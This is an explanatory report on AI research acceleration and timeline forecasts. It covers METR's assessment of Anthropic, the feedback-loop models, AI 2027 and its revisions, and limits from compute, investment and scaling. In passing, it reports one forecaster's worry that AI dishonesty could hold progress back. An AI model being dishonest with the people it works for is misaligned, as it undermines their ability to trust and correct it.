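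Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He wrote that publishing the causes of the speedup would harm the company commercially and show competitors how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions, including that AI was speeding up research and that the size of the speedup was hard to determine. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks".

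Anthropic was preparing to go public at the time, which gave it a reason to appear to be making rapid progress. METR controlled its own conclusions, but it could only analyse the data Anthropic chose to provide. It also studied only one company. If Anthropic was partly catching up with competitors after a slow period, its acceleration would overstate that of the whole field.

### Anthropic's earlier figures

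Anthropic had published lower estimates during the months before METR's assessment. The table shows how the figures compare.

| Estimate | Acceleration | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's public Risk Report, August 2026 | Less than 2 | The company's overall judgement |
| Private version of the same report | Just below 2, possibly more | The company's overall judgement |
| Claude Opus 5.5 system card, September 2026 | At least 1.5 | The company's estimate |
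| Claude Haiku 5.5 system card | About 1.7 | AECI, without the newest internal models |
| METR, November 2026 | 1.9 | AECI, including unreleased models |
| METR, November 2026 | 1.4 | Models from all developers |
| METR, November 2026 | About 2 | Overall judgement |

In its public August report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by a factor of less than two. In the private version, which Brinsa describes, the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speedup factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

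KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". The company's estimate of 1.97 is less than two, but a reader of the public version would not have guessed that it was so close.

In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it thought these models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. When METR reviewed the February report, it had objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research before fully automating it. Such acceleration seems to have been happening by autumn.

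METR's November assessment replaces the system-card figures as an estimate of Anthropic's current pace because it includes newer models. The automation index is still useful because it measures the share of the work that AI leads. An increase in that share could show AI taking over research before any acceleration appears in benchmark scores.

### Could the feedback still be weak?

Several forecasters had expected much less acceleration. The blogger thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. In September, Naam argued in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that there was little sign of AI rapidly improving itself. One of his reasons was that he saw no clear rise in models' success at OpenAI's real research tasks.

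Later evidence from both companies weakens Naam's case. He could not see the unreleased Anthropic models that made the acceleration in METR's assessment look lasting. OpenAI's own figures, which METR's assessment did not cover, show that its models' success rate on research tasks of four to eight hours more than doubled between March and October. Naam's broader point that models do much worse on real work than on tidy tests still holds, because METR's main measurement uses the kind of task on which models do best.

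In a July note, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, METR researchers Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham asked whether AI's contribution to research could make the acceleration self-sustaining. In a second METR note, from mid-August, Cunningham and Nate Rush looked for faster discovery in public data on cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms. That note is too early to reflect any discoveries made by the autumn models.

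Even if AI doubles the speed of research, the acceleration may not sustain itself. Suppose each new model makes research 1.3 times as fast, but the next improvement of the same size takes 1.5 times as much research. Each improvement then takes about 1.15 times as long as the last, and progress slows down even though AI is helping more. If the next improvement takes only 1.2 times as much research, each one takes about 92% as long as the last, and progress keeps accelerating.

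METR's estimate doesn't show which of these cases is right, because it gives one average rate for the year after October 2025. METR found no evidence of a shortage of ideas, compute or data that would stop further progress within 12 months. But its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more, and Anthropic redacted the details. A second assessment with the same index would be more informative. If Anthropic's scores were still rising at 1.9 times the old rate a year later, even with much better models helping, that would suggest the feedback is weak.

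## How do forecasters turn faster AI research into a date?

To estimate a date, forecasters model a feedback loop in which better AI speeds up research and faster research produces better AI. The most detailed models come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. In August 2026, its three forecasters gave median dates for an automated coder between November 2027 and January 2030. In November, they forecast that a superhuman AI researcher, a more demanding milestone, would probably arrive in 2027. They changed their forecasts mainly because of METR's assessment of Anthropic. Critics dispute both how much of the acceleration AI caused and how far it can be extrapolated.

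### The feedback loop

As AI improves, it contributes more to research, but each further improvement also takes more research to find. Economists often describe this contest with a simple equation. Let S be the quality of AI software, measured so that doubling S is as useful as doubling the compute it runs on. Let I be the research input, the amount of research done per year. Then

growth rate of S = c × I^λ × S^(−β)

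- c is a constant that sets the overall speed.
- λ (lambda) is how much extra research helps. Doubling I multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, which is less than two if researchers duplicate each other's work.
- β (beta) is how quickly ideas get harder to find. Each doubling of S divides the growth rate by 2^β.

If AI does all the research, doubling S lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so I grows in proportion to S. The growth rate of S is then proportional to S^(λ − β). As the software improves, growth speeds up if λ is larger than β and slows down if λ is smaller, even though AI is doing more research than ever.

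If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, each doubling of software quality takes 2^(−0.2), or 87%, as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes six months, infinitely many doublings would take about 46 months in total. No real process can double without limit, so the equation must eventually fail, but software could improve a great deal first. If λ is 0.4 and β is 0.6 instead, each doubling takes 15% longer than the last, and the eleventh takes two years.

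Neither number is well established for language models. Past progress gives a rough estimate of their ratio, which is enough to tell whether growth speeds up. While people did the research, software improved at a fairly steady rate, so the benefit of growing research input must have roughly cancelled the growing difficulty. That implies

λ/β = (growth rate of S)/(growth rate of I)

with both rates on a logarithmic scale. Training became about three times as efficient each year after 2020, but outsiders don't know how fast the companies' research input grew. The table shows how much depends on it.

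| Yearly growth in research input | λ/β | λ/β × 0.55, if compute for experiments stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| 2-fold | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| 4-fold | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Growth speeds up where the value is above one. The last column allows for the fact that research needs compute for experiments as well as researchers. It uses a formula by Ryan Greenblatt, which Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, also uses:

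speed of software progress = constant × labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

If better software multiplies the labour but the company gets no more chips, doubling S raises the research input by a factor of only 2^0.55, or 1.46. Growth then speeds up only if 0.55 × λ is larger than β. In the middle row of the table, this changes the result from acceleration to slowdown. Better software may also reduce the compute that experiments need, which would put the true value between the two columns.

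### What METR's assessment says about the loop

Tom Davidson, whose earlier forecasts used the success rates of research projects, now studies this feedback loop at the research organisation Forethought. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), he divides the loop into three links and examines what METR's assessment implies about each. A higher capability score gives a company more research labour, more labour adds to its total research effort, and more effort raises the score again.

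He changed his mind most about the link from capability to labour. Useful research labour at Anthropic seems to have risen much more than he would have expected from about two years of normal progress on the index. He also became slightly more confident that research effort raises capability, because part of the acceleration in late 2025 seems to have come from progress becoming easier.

The evidence is less informative about whether compute will hold research back. Anthropic could hardly have doubled its pace if extra labour barely helped without faster growth in compute, so the evidence counts against that most extreme view. But it doesn't test a moderate view that Davidson finds more plausible, in which compute limits the speedup to several times today's pace.

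For example, suppose researchers spend a fifth of a project waiting for experiments to run, and AI can't shorten that wait. Even if AI made all the other work instantaneous, the project would go only five times as fast. It would already go about twice as fast if AI made the other work 2.7 times as fast. A company that has doubled its pace could therefore be heading towards a limit of five times its original pace without having seen any sign of it.

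Some algorithms may also work only in larger training runs, so researchers would need more chips to discover or use them. Davidson concludes that accelerating progress has become more likely but "could still go either way". He adds that full automation would make AI progress much faster even if it did not then keep accelerating.

### *AI 2027* and its critics

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in April 2025. It is a month-by-month story about a fictional company, OpenBrain. In the story, OpenBrain's AI takes over the company's programming and then its research in 2027, which soon leads to superintelligence.

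When *AI 2027* came out, lead author Daniel Kokotajlo still thought 2027 was the most likely single year, but his median had moved to 2028, according to *Introducing AI 2027*, an Astral Codex Ten post by a co-author. Other members of the team had medians between the late 2020s and early 2030s. The post suggests reading the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning that about four in five plausible futures would be slower.

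A separate timelines model supported the story by estimating when AI would reach the level of a superhuman coder, a slightly higher bar than the automated coder. One version extended METR's time-horizon trend. Another estimated when AI would do nearly as well as possible on a set of research-engineering tasks, then added time for the differences between those tasks and real work. Co-author Eli Lifland's version gave a median of December 2028, but he moved his own forecast to 2030 to allow for mistakes in the model.

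In June 2025 the blogger titotal published a long critique of the model. One of its main objections was to the model's superexponential curve, in which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes five months, the time horizon becomes infinite after 50 months, whatever its starting value.

The current ability of AI therefore has little effect on the forecast date. Suppose the target is a task that takes a person 2,000 hours. The curve reaches it in about 34 months from a starting horizon of one hour, and in about 45 months from one second. This 3,600-fold difference in the starting horizon changes the date by 11 months, compared with almost five years if the doubling time were constant. titotal also argued that the curve fitted past data poorly and was chosen with too little justification.

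The forecasters accepted some of the criticisms and corrected the model, but they still thought a superexponential curve was more plausible than an exponential one. The argument that fully capable AI would have no finite horizon may be a reason to expect the curve to bend upwards eventually, but it doesn't show how soon or by how much. titotal's objection is therefore strongest against the precise dates, which depended heavily on an assumption that the available data couldn't test.

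### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the group replaced this model with the AI Futures Model. It simulates the feedback loop in small steps of time:

1. The model starts with effective compute, which combines training compute with the efficiency of the software.
2. Effective compute determines how much of the coding AI can do and how good its *research taste* is, meaning its judgement about which experiments to run and what to learn from them.
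3. Coding labour and compute determine how many experiments the company can run, and research taste determines how much progress it gets from them.
4. That progress raises effective compute, and the calculation repeats.

The new model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one did, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point. *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* (一色, 2026), an article on a Japanese technology site, gives the new model's typical dates as May 2031 for an automated coder and July 2034 for superintelligence. The article attributes the later dates to shortages of electricity, data centres and chips. 一色 had considered *AI 2027* close to fortune-telling and recommends treating the new dates as a thought experiment.

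The December version used METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder would need. By August 2026 the group was dissatisfied with this method, because nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) therefore added two other methods. One extrapolates the uplift that AI gives a company's software engineers. The other extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company, which had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The update gave the uplift method the most weight.

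All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as a reason for more confidence. But the same people guessed the inputs for each method, and the rest of the model was the same. The AI Futures Project acknowledged that its forecasters might have unconsciously picked values that confirmed their existing views, though they tried not to look at the results beforehand. Lifland did see the results of a simplified model before he chose his values for uplift.

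### A date from three numbers

The simplified model shows how the uplift method works. An uplift of 1 means that AI doesn't help at all, so the model extrapolates (uplift − 1), the part that AI adds. It assumes that this quantity doubles at regular intervals:

months until an automated coder = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1)/(uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates in August 2026 were an uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a threshold of 20. The doubling applies to the uplift minus 1, which therefore has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes about 4.2 doublings (log₂ 19), or 21 months, so the automated coder arrives in May 2028.

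The table changes one number at a time.

| Change | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Current uplift is 1.2 | May 2029 |
| Current uplift is 4 | September 2027 |
| Doubling takes 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Doubling takes 10 months | March 2030 |
| Threshold is 10 | December 2027 |
| Threshold is 32 | September 2028 |

The doubling time matters most, because it multiplies everything else. If it is twice as long as Kokotajlo thinks, the date moves 21 months later. If the added part of today's uplift is half as large as he thinks, the date moves one doubling later, or five months. The threshold matters least, and nobody can observe it yet. Kokotajlo lowered it from the full model's 32 because a company can replace its engineers even if it uses AI inefficiently on coding tasks.

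The evidence for the doubling time is weak. In surveys of Anthropic's staff, reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The uplift above 1 therefore grew 12-fold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened this to about 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview, the model in the later survey, was unusually strong for its date. Kokotajlo then chose five months, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought progress was slower.

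They argue that exaggeration doesn't distort the growth rate if people exaggerate equally in both surveys. This is true if everyone inflates the added part by the same factor. But the 1.25 figure is a median from 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool, while the 4 is a geometric mean from a later survey. Part of the apparent growth could come from asking different people and averaging their answers differently.

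The full model gives earlier dates than this calculation if AI starts to speed up its own development, and later ones if growth in compute slows. The model also shortens the doubling time as AI gets close to doing every coding task. In August the group made the model simulate the training of each new AI system, because a company can't benefit from many software improvements until it has trained a new system with them. This somewhat slowed the progress the model predicts after the automated coder.

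### The forecasts of August 2026

Each forecaster adjusted the model's results for whatever they thought it left out. The dates are for the case where development goes as fast as is technically feasible.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
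| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three forecasters nearly agree on the earliest plausible date, but their latest plausible dates differ by 40 years. Lifland's forecast has a long tail because the model may contain unknown mistakes and training data may run short. Halstead thought the model was overconfident, so he lowered its 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60%. He worried that poor judgement and dishonesty might hold AI back even if its technical skill kept improving.

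Kokotajlo made the smallest changes. He moved the model's date a month earlier because events seemed to be unfolding at about three-quarters of the speed described in *AI 2027*, a pace that would put an automated coder in mid-2027.

### The November revision

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts sharply earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic. They now expected a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) in 2027, provided there was no substantial deliberate slowdown. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected SAR soonest, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Lifland's median had been about 2030.

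The forecasters also estimated the chance that a "top-expert-dominating AI" would arrive before 2028, with individual probabilities ranging from 35% to 65%. Such an AI would outperform the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, so it could automate all white-collar work.

Lifland and colleagues converted METR's estimates into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. The measured speedup of 1.9 gives almost the same result if AI caused 80% of the increase, since 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72. In *AI 2027*, AI's contribution reached this level five months later, in about April 2027.

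They used several methods to turn the new evidence into a date for SAR:

| Method | Date for SAR | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered AI Futures Model | February 2027 | The acceleration due to AI is 1.7 in November 2026 |
| Research taste | July or September 2027 | AI's research judgement keeps improving at the recent rate |
| Uplift per index point | July or December 2027 | Each point of capability adds more uplift than the last |
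| Anthropic's automation levels | Late 2027 | AI keeps taking over research tasks along the recent trend |
| Davidson's simple model | Some time in 2027 | Software progress can keep accelerating without more chips |
| Self-reported uplift | Mid-2028 | The productivity gains staff report keep growing exponentially |

The extrapolations from research taste, automation levels and self-reported uplift leave out any further acceleration as AI takes over more research. Including it would make their dates earlier. But staff may exaggerate how much AI helps them, in which case the date based on self-reported uplift should be later.

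The automation method can be roughly checked by extending the trend in the share of research that Claude "led", which rose from about 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. A straight line through those two points reaches 100% in about February 2028, while an S-shaped curve reaches 99% in about June 2027 because it grows fastest in the middle. The late-2027 date lies between them. However, people still supervise the work that Claude leads, so even 100% would not show that the company could do without them.

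Davidson's model gives an early date only if the feedback loop is strong enough to sustain itself, and he doesn't think the evidence has settled whether it is. He is therefore less confident of an early date than the table suggests.

### How much depends on one assessment

The AI Futures Model runs many simulations, each with different values for its uncertain inputs. For the earliest date, in February, Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulations in which AI was speeding up progress by about 1.7 times in November 2026. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, an acceleration that large had less than a 4% chance, so the February date comes from a small and extreme part of the model's original range.

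This is a reasonable way to learn from a surprising fact, but METR's figure is an uncertain estimate. Suppose the true chance of such a large acceleration was 4% before anyone saw the assessment. Suppose also that METR would report a figure this high half the time if it was true, and a tenth of the time if the real acceleration was smaller. The chance that the large acceleration is real is then

(0.04 × 0.5)/(0.04 × 0.5 + 0.96 × 0.1) = 17%

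Filtering treats this chance as 100%. The 10% and 50% are invented. The original 4% was probably too low. Zvi argues in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the companies had already said enough about their pace for forecasters to expect much of what METR found. Starting from 30% instead of 4% raises the result to 68%, so how far forecasters should move their estimates after the assessment depends on how wrong the model already was.

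In the median filtered simulation, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. Halstead mentions preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched experts' research taste on tasks with checkable answers. But models failed to design useful evaluations for METR. The assumption looks optimistic, because a research leader's work is closer to choosing a worthwhile question with no answer key than to solving tasks with checkable answers.

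Lifland and colleagues also tried assuming an acceleration of 1.2 in May 2026, which made the predicted dates later because it implied slower growth up to November. METR's own range matters even more, because at its lower end the acceleration due to AI is only about 1.2, the level assumed for May, and the August forecasts would need little change.

Measurements of uplift have been unstable too. A critique on Second Thoughts cited the AI Futures Project's earlier estimate that uplift was only 17% of what *AI 2027* had predicted by that point. A few months later, the AI Futures Project thought AI's contribution was ahead of the scenario. AI improved in between, but such a large reversal probably also reflects how hard uplift is to measure.

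The methods that don't start from METR's estimate still use figures from Anthropic's staff or its automation index. If Anthropic is unusual, most of the dates in the table are wrong in the same direction, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among six independent methods would be.

### Disputes over the cause

Tadepalli argues that AI caused less than half of Anthropic's acceleration. If AI makes researchers more productive, the company has a strong incentive to give them more compute, because they need it to test their ideas. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but a company can expand its compute for experiments without growing its training runs any faster.

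In Greenblatt's formula, labour has to rise 3.5-fold to double the speed of research if compute stays the same. If labour and compute for experiments rise by the same factor, each only has to double. Doubling labour alone would make research 1.46 times as fast, which is 46% of the increase from doubling both. If we apply Tadepalli's upper limit of one half to METR's figure of 1.9, the acceleration due to AI would be at most 1.45, not 1.7.

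He infers this increase in compute from the company's incentives. The increase still matters to the forecast because buying more chips takes money and time, and a company can't keep doubling its compute for experiments as easily as it can copy software. Naam reports a related conclusion from the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think faster growth in inputs such as spending probably accounts for a large part of the speedup, though they don't settle what AI contributed.

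Naam also estimates that the original *AI 2027* overestimated the length of real tasks AI could complete by a factor of more than 100. If that length grows exponentially, doubling every four months, a 100-fold error would delay the forecast by only a little over two years, because a factor of 100 is 6.6 doublings. The error would matter much more if reliability on real work keeps growing as slowly as Naam thinks, because the delay would then increase with time.

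The date can depend heavily on the model's design. In a note published by METR in February 2026, Thomas Kwa reduced the AI Futures Model to eight parameters and got 99% automation of AI research in about 2032. He made that forecast nine months before the Anthropic assessment, so it doesn't contradict the new evidence, but it shows that a simpler version of the same loop can give a date later than 2027.

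Zvi accepts most of the case for earlier dates but puts the chance of SAR in 2027 slightly below 50%. Without a slowdown, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. He thinks some people have overreacted by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the normal expectation. His position fits the evidence better than a confident forecast of 2027, because small changes in the estimated growth rate can move these dates by a year or more.

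### From an automated researcher to transformative AI

A superhuman AI researcher would still have to develop systems that can do other work, such as running a business or arguing a legal case, and that could require new training data and more experiments. The AI Futures Project expects this step to be short because AI would be doing the research by then.

Forecasters have disagreed about how long it would take to get from an automated coder to superintelligence. With Lifland's inputs, the December 2025 model gave a 38% chance that better research taste alone could sustain accelerating progress. The median simulation took five years to reach superintelligence after an automated coder. Lifland's own median was two years, and Kokotajlo's was a year and a half.

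In August, Lifland again expected faster progress than the model predicted, because AI might also automate the design and production of chips. To allow for faster chip production, Halstead capped the time between an automated coder and top-expert-dominating AI at two years, five years, ten years or not at all, with equal probability. He also gave a 25% chance that this period must last at least six months, because some stages of research have to happen one after another.

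When introducing a pilot study on the impacts of AI acceleration, METR (2025) noted that some people expect automated AI research to transform the economy, while others are sceptical. They disagree partly about what would happen after a lab succeeded in automating its research. AI that could do all white-collar work would still need enough chips to do it at scale, and many of the largest economic changes would also need factories, robots and power plants.

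A forecaster might think there is a 50% chance that SAR arrives by the end of 2027, a 60% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work follows within two years, and a 50% chance that an economic transformation follows within another five. Multiplying these gives a 15% chance of transformation by the end of 2034 along that path. Slower routes would raise the total, but someone who forecasts SAR in 2027 can still think transformative AI will probably arrive after 2034.

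## What could slow or stop the trend?

The forecasts of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 assume that AI keeps improving at roughly its recent pace. Developers probably can't keep expanding their compute at the current rate until 2030, because the cost would outgrow what even the largest companies can pay. Slower growth in compute would delay the later milestones far more than those forecast for 2027. Some researchers think that no amount of compute will get language models to general intelligence, although several of their specific predictions have already failed. Companies or governments could also choose to slow down, and in November 2026 Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks.

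### How large can training runs get?

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) examined whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. It estimated that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, about 10,000 times GPT-4's, would probably be feasible by then. If methods keep improving threefold a year, such a run would be equivalent to about 10^34 FLOP with 2020 methods, well inside the range of Cotra's neural-network anchors.

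| Constraint | Largest training run it allows by 2030 |
|---|---|
| Electricity at a single site | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 FLOP |
| Electricity across a network of US sites | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 FLOP |
| Chip production | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 FLOP |
| Training data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP |
| Delays inside the computation | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 FLOP |

Epoch AI expected electricity to run short first. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train, needed 27 megawatts, and the 2030 run would use 5,000 times as much compute. More efficient chips, less precise arithmetic and longer training runs should together cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama did, or 6 gigawatts. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts across all its data centres at the end of 2025 and was aiming for more than ten in 2027.

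The data limit depends on the scaling law. At 20 tokens per parameter, training on D tokens takes 6 × (D/20) × D = 0.3 × D² FLOP, so twice the data supports four times the compute. For Epoch AI's low estimate of 400 trillion tokens, the formula gives about 5 × 10^28 FLOP, close to the figure in the table. Reinforcement learning makes a shortage of text less serious because a model can practise on tasks without new human writing.

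Growth was still on schedule in 2025. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists is Grok 4, released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If training compute grew fourfold a year from then, the largest run would reach 2 × 10^29 FLOP in late 2029.

Larger data centres also take longer to build. xAI finished its first Colossus cluster, which needs about 300 megawatts, in 122 days. Meta's Hyperion, at more than 1.5 gigawatts, will take four to five years, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*. If a company waits to see what one cluster achieves before ordering another ten times as large, a two-year wait limits growth in cluster size to 3.2-fold a year, and a three-year wait limits it to 2.2-fold. So far, companies have avoided this limit by ordering early. Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled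 every seven months since August 2024.

### Who pays for it?

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft made capital investments of over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They planned to spend $720–740 billion over the year. Google, Meta and Amazon together had $36.4 billion left after investment in the third quarter of 2025, but were $45.2 billion short in the same quarter of 2026. Finance.ua's *Техногіганти втратили $900 млрд капіталізації через ШІ*, which relays these figures from the *Financial Times*, adds that the largest technology companies lost almost $900 billion in market value after reporting their results.

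The companies still plan to spend more. Alphabet, Google's parent, expects to invest over $300 billion in 2027, up from about $200 billion. UDN's *微軟資本支出低於預期！揭原因非AI投資縮手 CoreWeave、Nebius盤後重挫* reports that Microsoft invested less than planned in the third quarter only because outside suppliers delivered computing capacity late. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* cites a Bank of America estimate that the big cloud companies could invest up to $1,163 billion in 2027 and be $163 billion short of the money to cover it.

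If the Bank of America estimate covers roughly the same companies, investment would grow by about 59%. Chips deliver about 30% more computation per dollar each year, so the amount of new compute would slightly more than double (1.59 × 1.3 ≈ 2.1). According to Epoch AI, the computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023.

For a while, the leading AI companies can increase their compute faster than the world's total grows by taking a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI and Anthropic used 15–20% of them at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) gives an example in which the two companies start with 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples. They would use about 80% of the total within five years, or in three if the world's compute grows only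 2.5-fold a year.

After that, they can't grow much faster than the supply of chips. Fourfold growth would then require investment to triple every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027 to more than $9 trillion in 2029, or about 8% of current annual world output. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI is already speeding up economic growth dramatically. It doesn't expect progress to stop, because even constant spending would keep adding chips.

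### What slower compute growth does to the dates

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out how METR's time horizon would respond. In their model, compute helps in two ways: developers use it to train larger models, and researchers use it for the experiments that produce better methods. The result is

growth of the horizon = γ × (growth of training compute + λ/β × growth of experimental compute)

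Here γ is how strongly the horizon responds to effective compute, and λ and β have the same meaning as in the previous section's feedback loop. If both kinds of compute grow half as fast, doubling each year instead of quadrupling, the horizon also grows half as fast, so one that doubled every four months would double every eight.

The table applies this to the earlier projection from Claude Mythos Preview, which started in April 2026 and assumed a four-month doubling time throughout.

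| Horizon to reach | Constant growth | Compute growth halves in January 2027 | Compute growth halves in January 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work-month, 50% success | May 2027 | October 2027 | May 2027 |
| Work-year, 50% success | July 2028 | February 2030 | February 2029 |
| Work-month, 80% success | January 2028 | February 2029 | February 2028 |
| Work-year, 80% success | March 2029 | June 2031 | June 2030 |

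A slowdown doubles the time remaining when it begins, so it delays the hardest milestones most. Whitfill and colleagues got longer delays because they started from METR's older, slower trend. When they used OpenAI's spending plans, in which compute growth slows from about 2028, the projected date for AI to complete month-long tasks with 50% success moved from 2029 to 2033. For 80% success, the delay was seven years.

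The researchers checked part of the model on Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two families of language models whose members differ in size but share training methods. The horizon rose with compute roughly as the model requires, with some levelling off among the largest language models. The researchers considered this evidence supportive but not decisive.

The larger uncertainty is that the model treats compute as the only input to research, which excludes the feedback loop behind the 2027 forecasts. Suppose that compute and research labour used to grow equally fast, and that compute growth then halves while AI keeps research labour growing at its old rate. With Greenblatt's exponents, methods would improve at 78% of their old rate (0.45 × 0.5 + 0.55). Since methods supply 46% of progress, overall progress would continue at 63% of its old rate rather than 50%. If AI made research labour grow faster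 than before, progress would slow even less.

### Does extra compute still buy as much?

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argues that progress will slow because each gain takes too much compute. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, he used charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. Giving the model 100 times as much compute to answer questions raised its score on a mathematics test from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times as much compute for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%, roughly half the gain. Matching the first gain would therefore take 10,000 times as much compute for reinforcement learning.

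Developers could make such increases at first because they started from very little. Suppose a company uses 100 units of compute for text prediction and one for reinforcement learning. Using 100 times as much for reinforcement learning only about doubles the total, from 101 to 200. Doing it again raises the total to 10,100, about 50 times as much. Ord concluded that most further gains would have to come from longer reasoning, which costs money every time someone uses the model. In February 2026, he wrote in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* that adding chips was "running out of steam" for text prediction and would soon do so for the other two methods. He expected progress to slow noticeably from 2027.

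Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the cost of any given ability falls about five- to tenfold a year. In April 2025, an OpenAI model generated 43 million tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath. That December, a newer one needed five million for a similar score. The newer model cost more per token, so the total cost fell about threefold in those eight months. At the fastest rate, tenfold a year, a task that costs $50,000 when AI first manages it would cost $500 two years later.

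Epoch AI also doubts the factor of 10,000, because OpenAI's charts show few data points and give no numbers for the amount of compute, and because better algorithms can make reinforcement learning much more efficient. But Epoch AI concedes that small, cheap models may look better on benchmarks than in practice.

The two positions are partly compatible, because falling costs make existing abilities affordable, while Ord is mainly concerned with the price of new ones. The best models kept improving at their recent pace through September 2026, but Ord didn't predict a slowdown before 2027.

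### Are language models the wrong route?

More compute won't help if the method can't produce general intelligence. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed 475 researchers for a March 2025 report, and 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. They answered before reasoning models had shown most of what they could do. The question was also only about scaling, and developers have since changed their methods too, so someone in the 76% could still expect AGI within a few years. Still, the result suggests that more than a fringe of the field doubts the current approach.

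Yann LeCun argues that text leaves out most of what people know about the physical world, because nobody needs to write it down. By his estimate, a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and taken in about 10^14 bytes through the eyes, roughly as much data as the text used to train a large language model. He thinks an intelligent system has to learn from sensory data how the world responds to its actions, and use that knowledge to plan. One reply is that most of what a child sees is repetitive, and that people born blind reason as well as anyone. Developers also now train many models on both text and images.

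LeCun made two claims specific enough to test, and both failed. In a 2022 interview, he said that no language model, not even a "GPT-5000", would learn from text that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within about a year, models answered such questions correctly. He also argued that long answers must go wrong, because if each token has a chance *e* of being a mistake, an answer of *n* tokens is right with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*. With one mistake per 1,000 tokens, that probability is 37% for 1,000 tokens and 0.005% for 10,000. But the formula holds only if a model never recovers from a mistake. Reasoning models often correct their mistakes, and they do better when they write more.

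His point about physical skill has held up better. A teenager learns to drive with a few dozen hours of practice, whereas self-driving cars have needed data from millions of miles. This gap matters a great deal for HLMI, which includes physical tasks, and for an economic transformation that depends on robots, but much less for a superhuman AI researcher, which would work at a computer.

François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system learns new skills. With enough training data, a developer can make a model good at almost any task, so a high score doesn't show that the model could handle an unfamiliar one. A child has heard or read perhaps 100 million words by early adolescence, while developers train models on more than ten trillion.

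Chollet designed his puzzles to require this kind of adaptation, and for years making language models larger hardly raised their scores. Then OpenAI's o3 solved most of the first set in December 2024. Chollet agreed this was a real advance but thought that o3's search through possible solutions made it more than a language model. The rapid gains on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026 count against the claim that systems built on language models can't handle unfamiliar puzzles. They don't refute his point about efficiency, because the models still needed vastly more data than a person to get that far.

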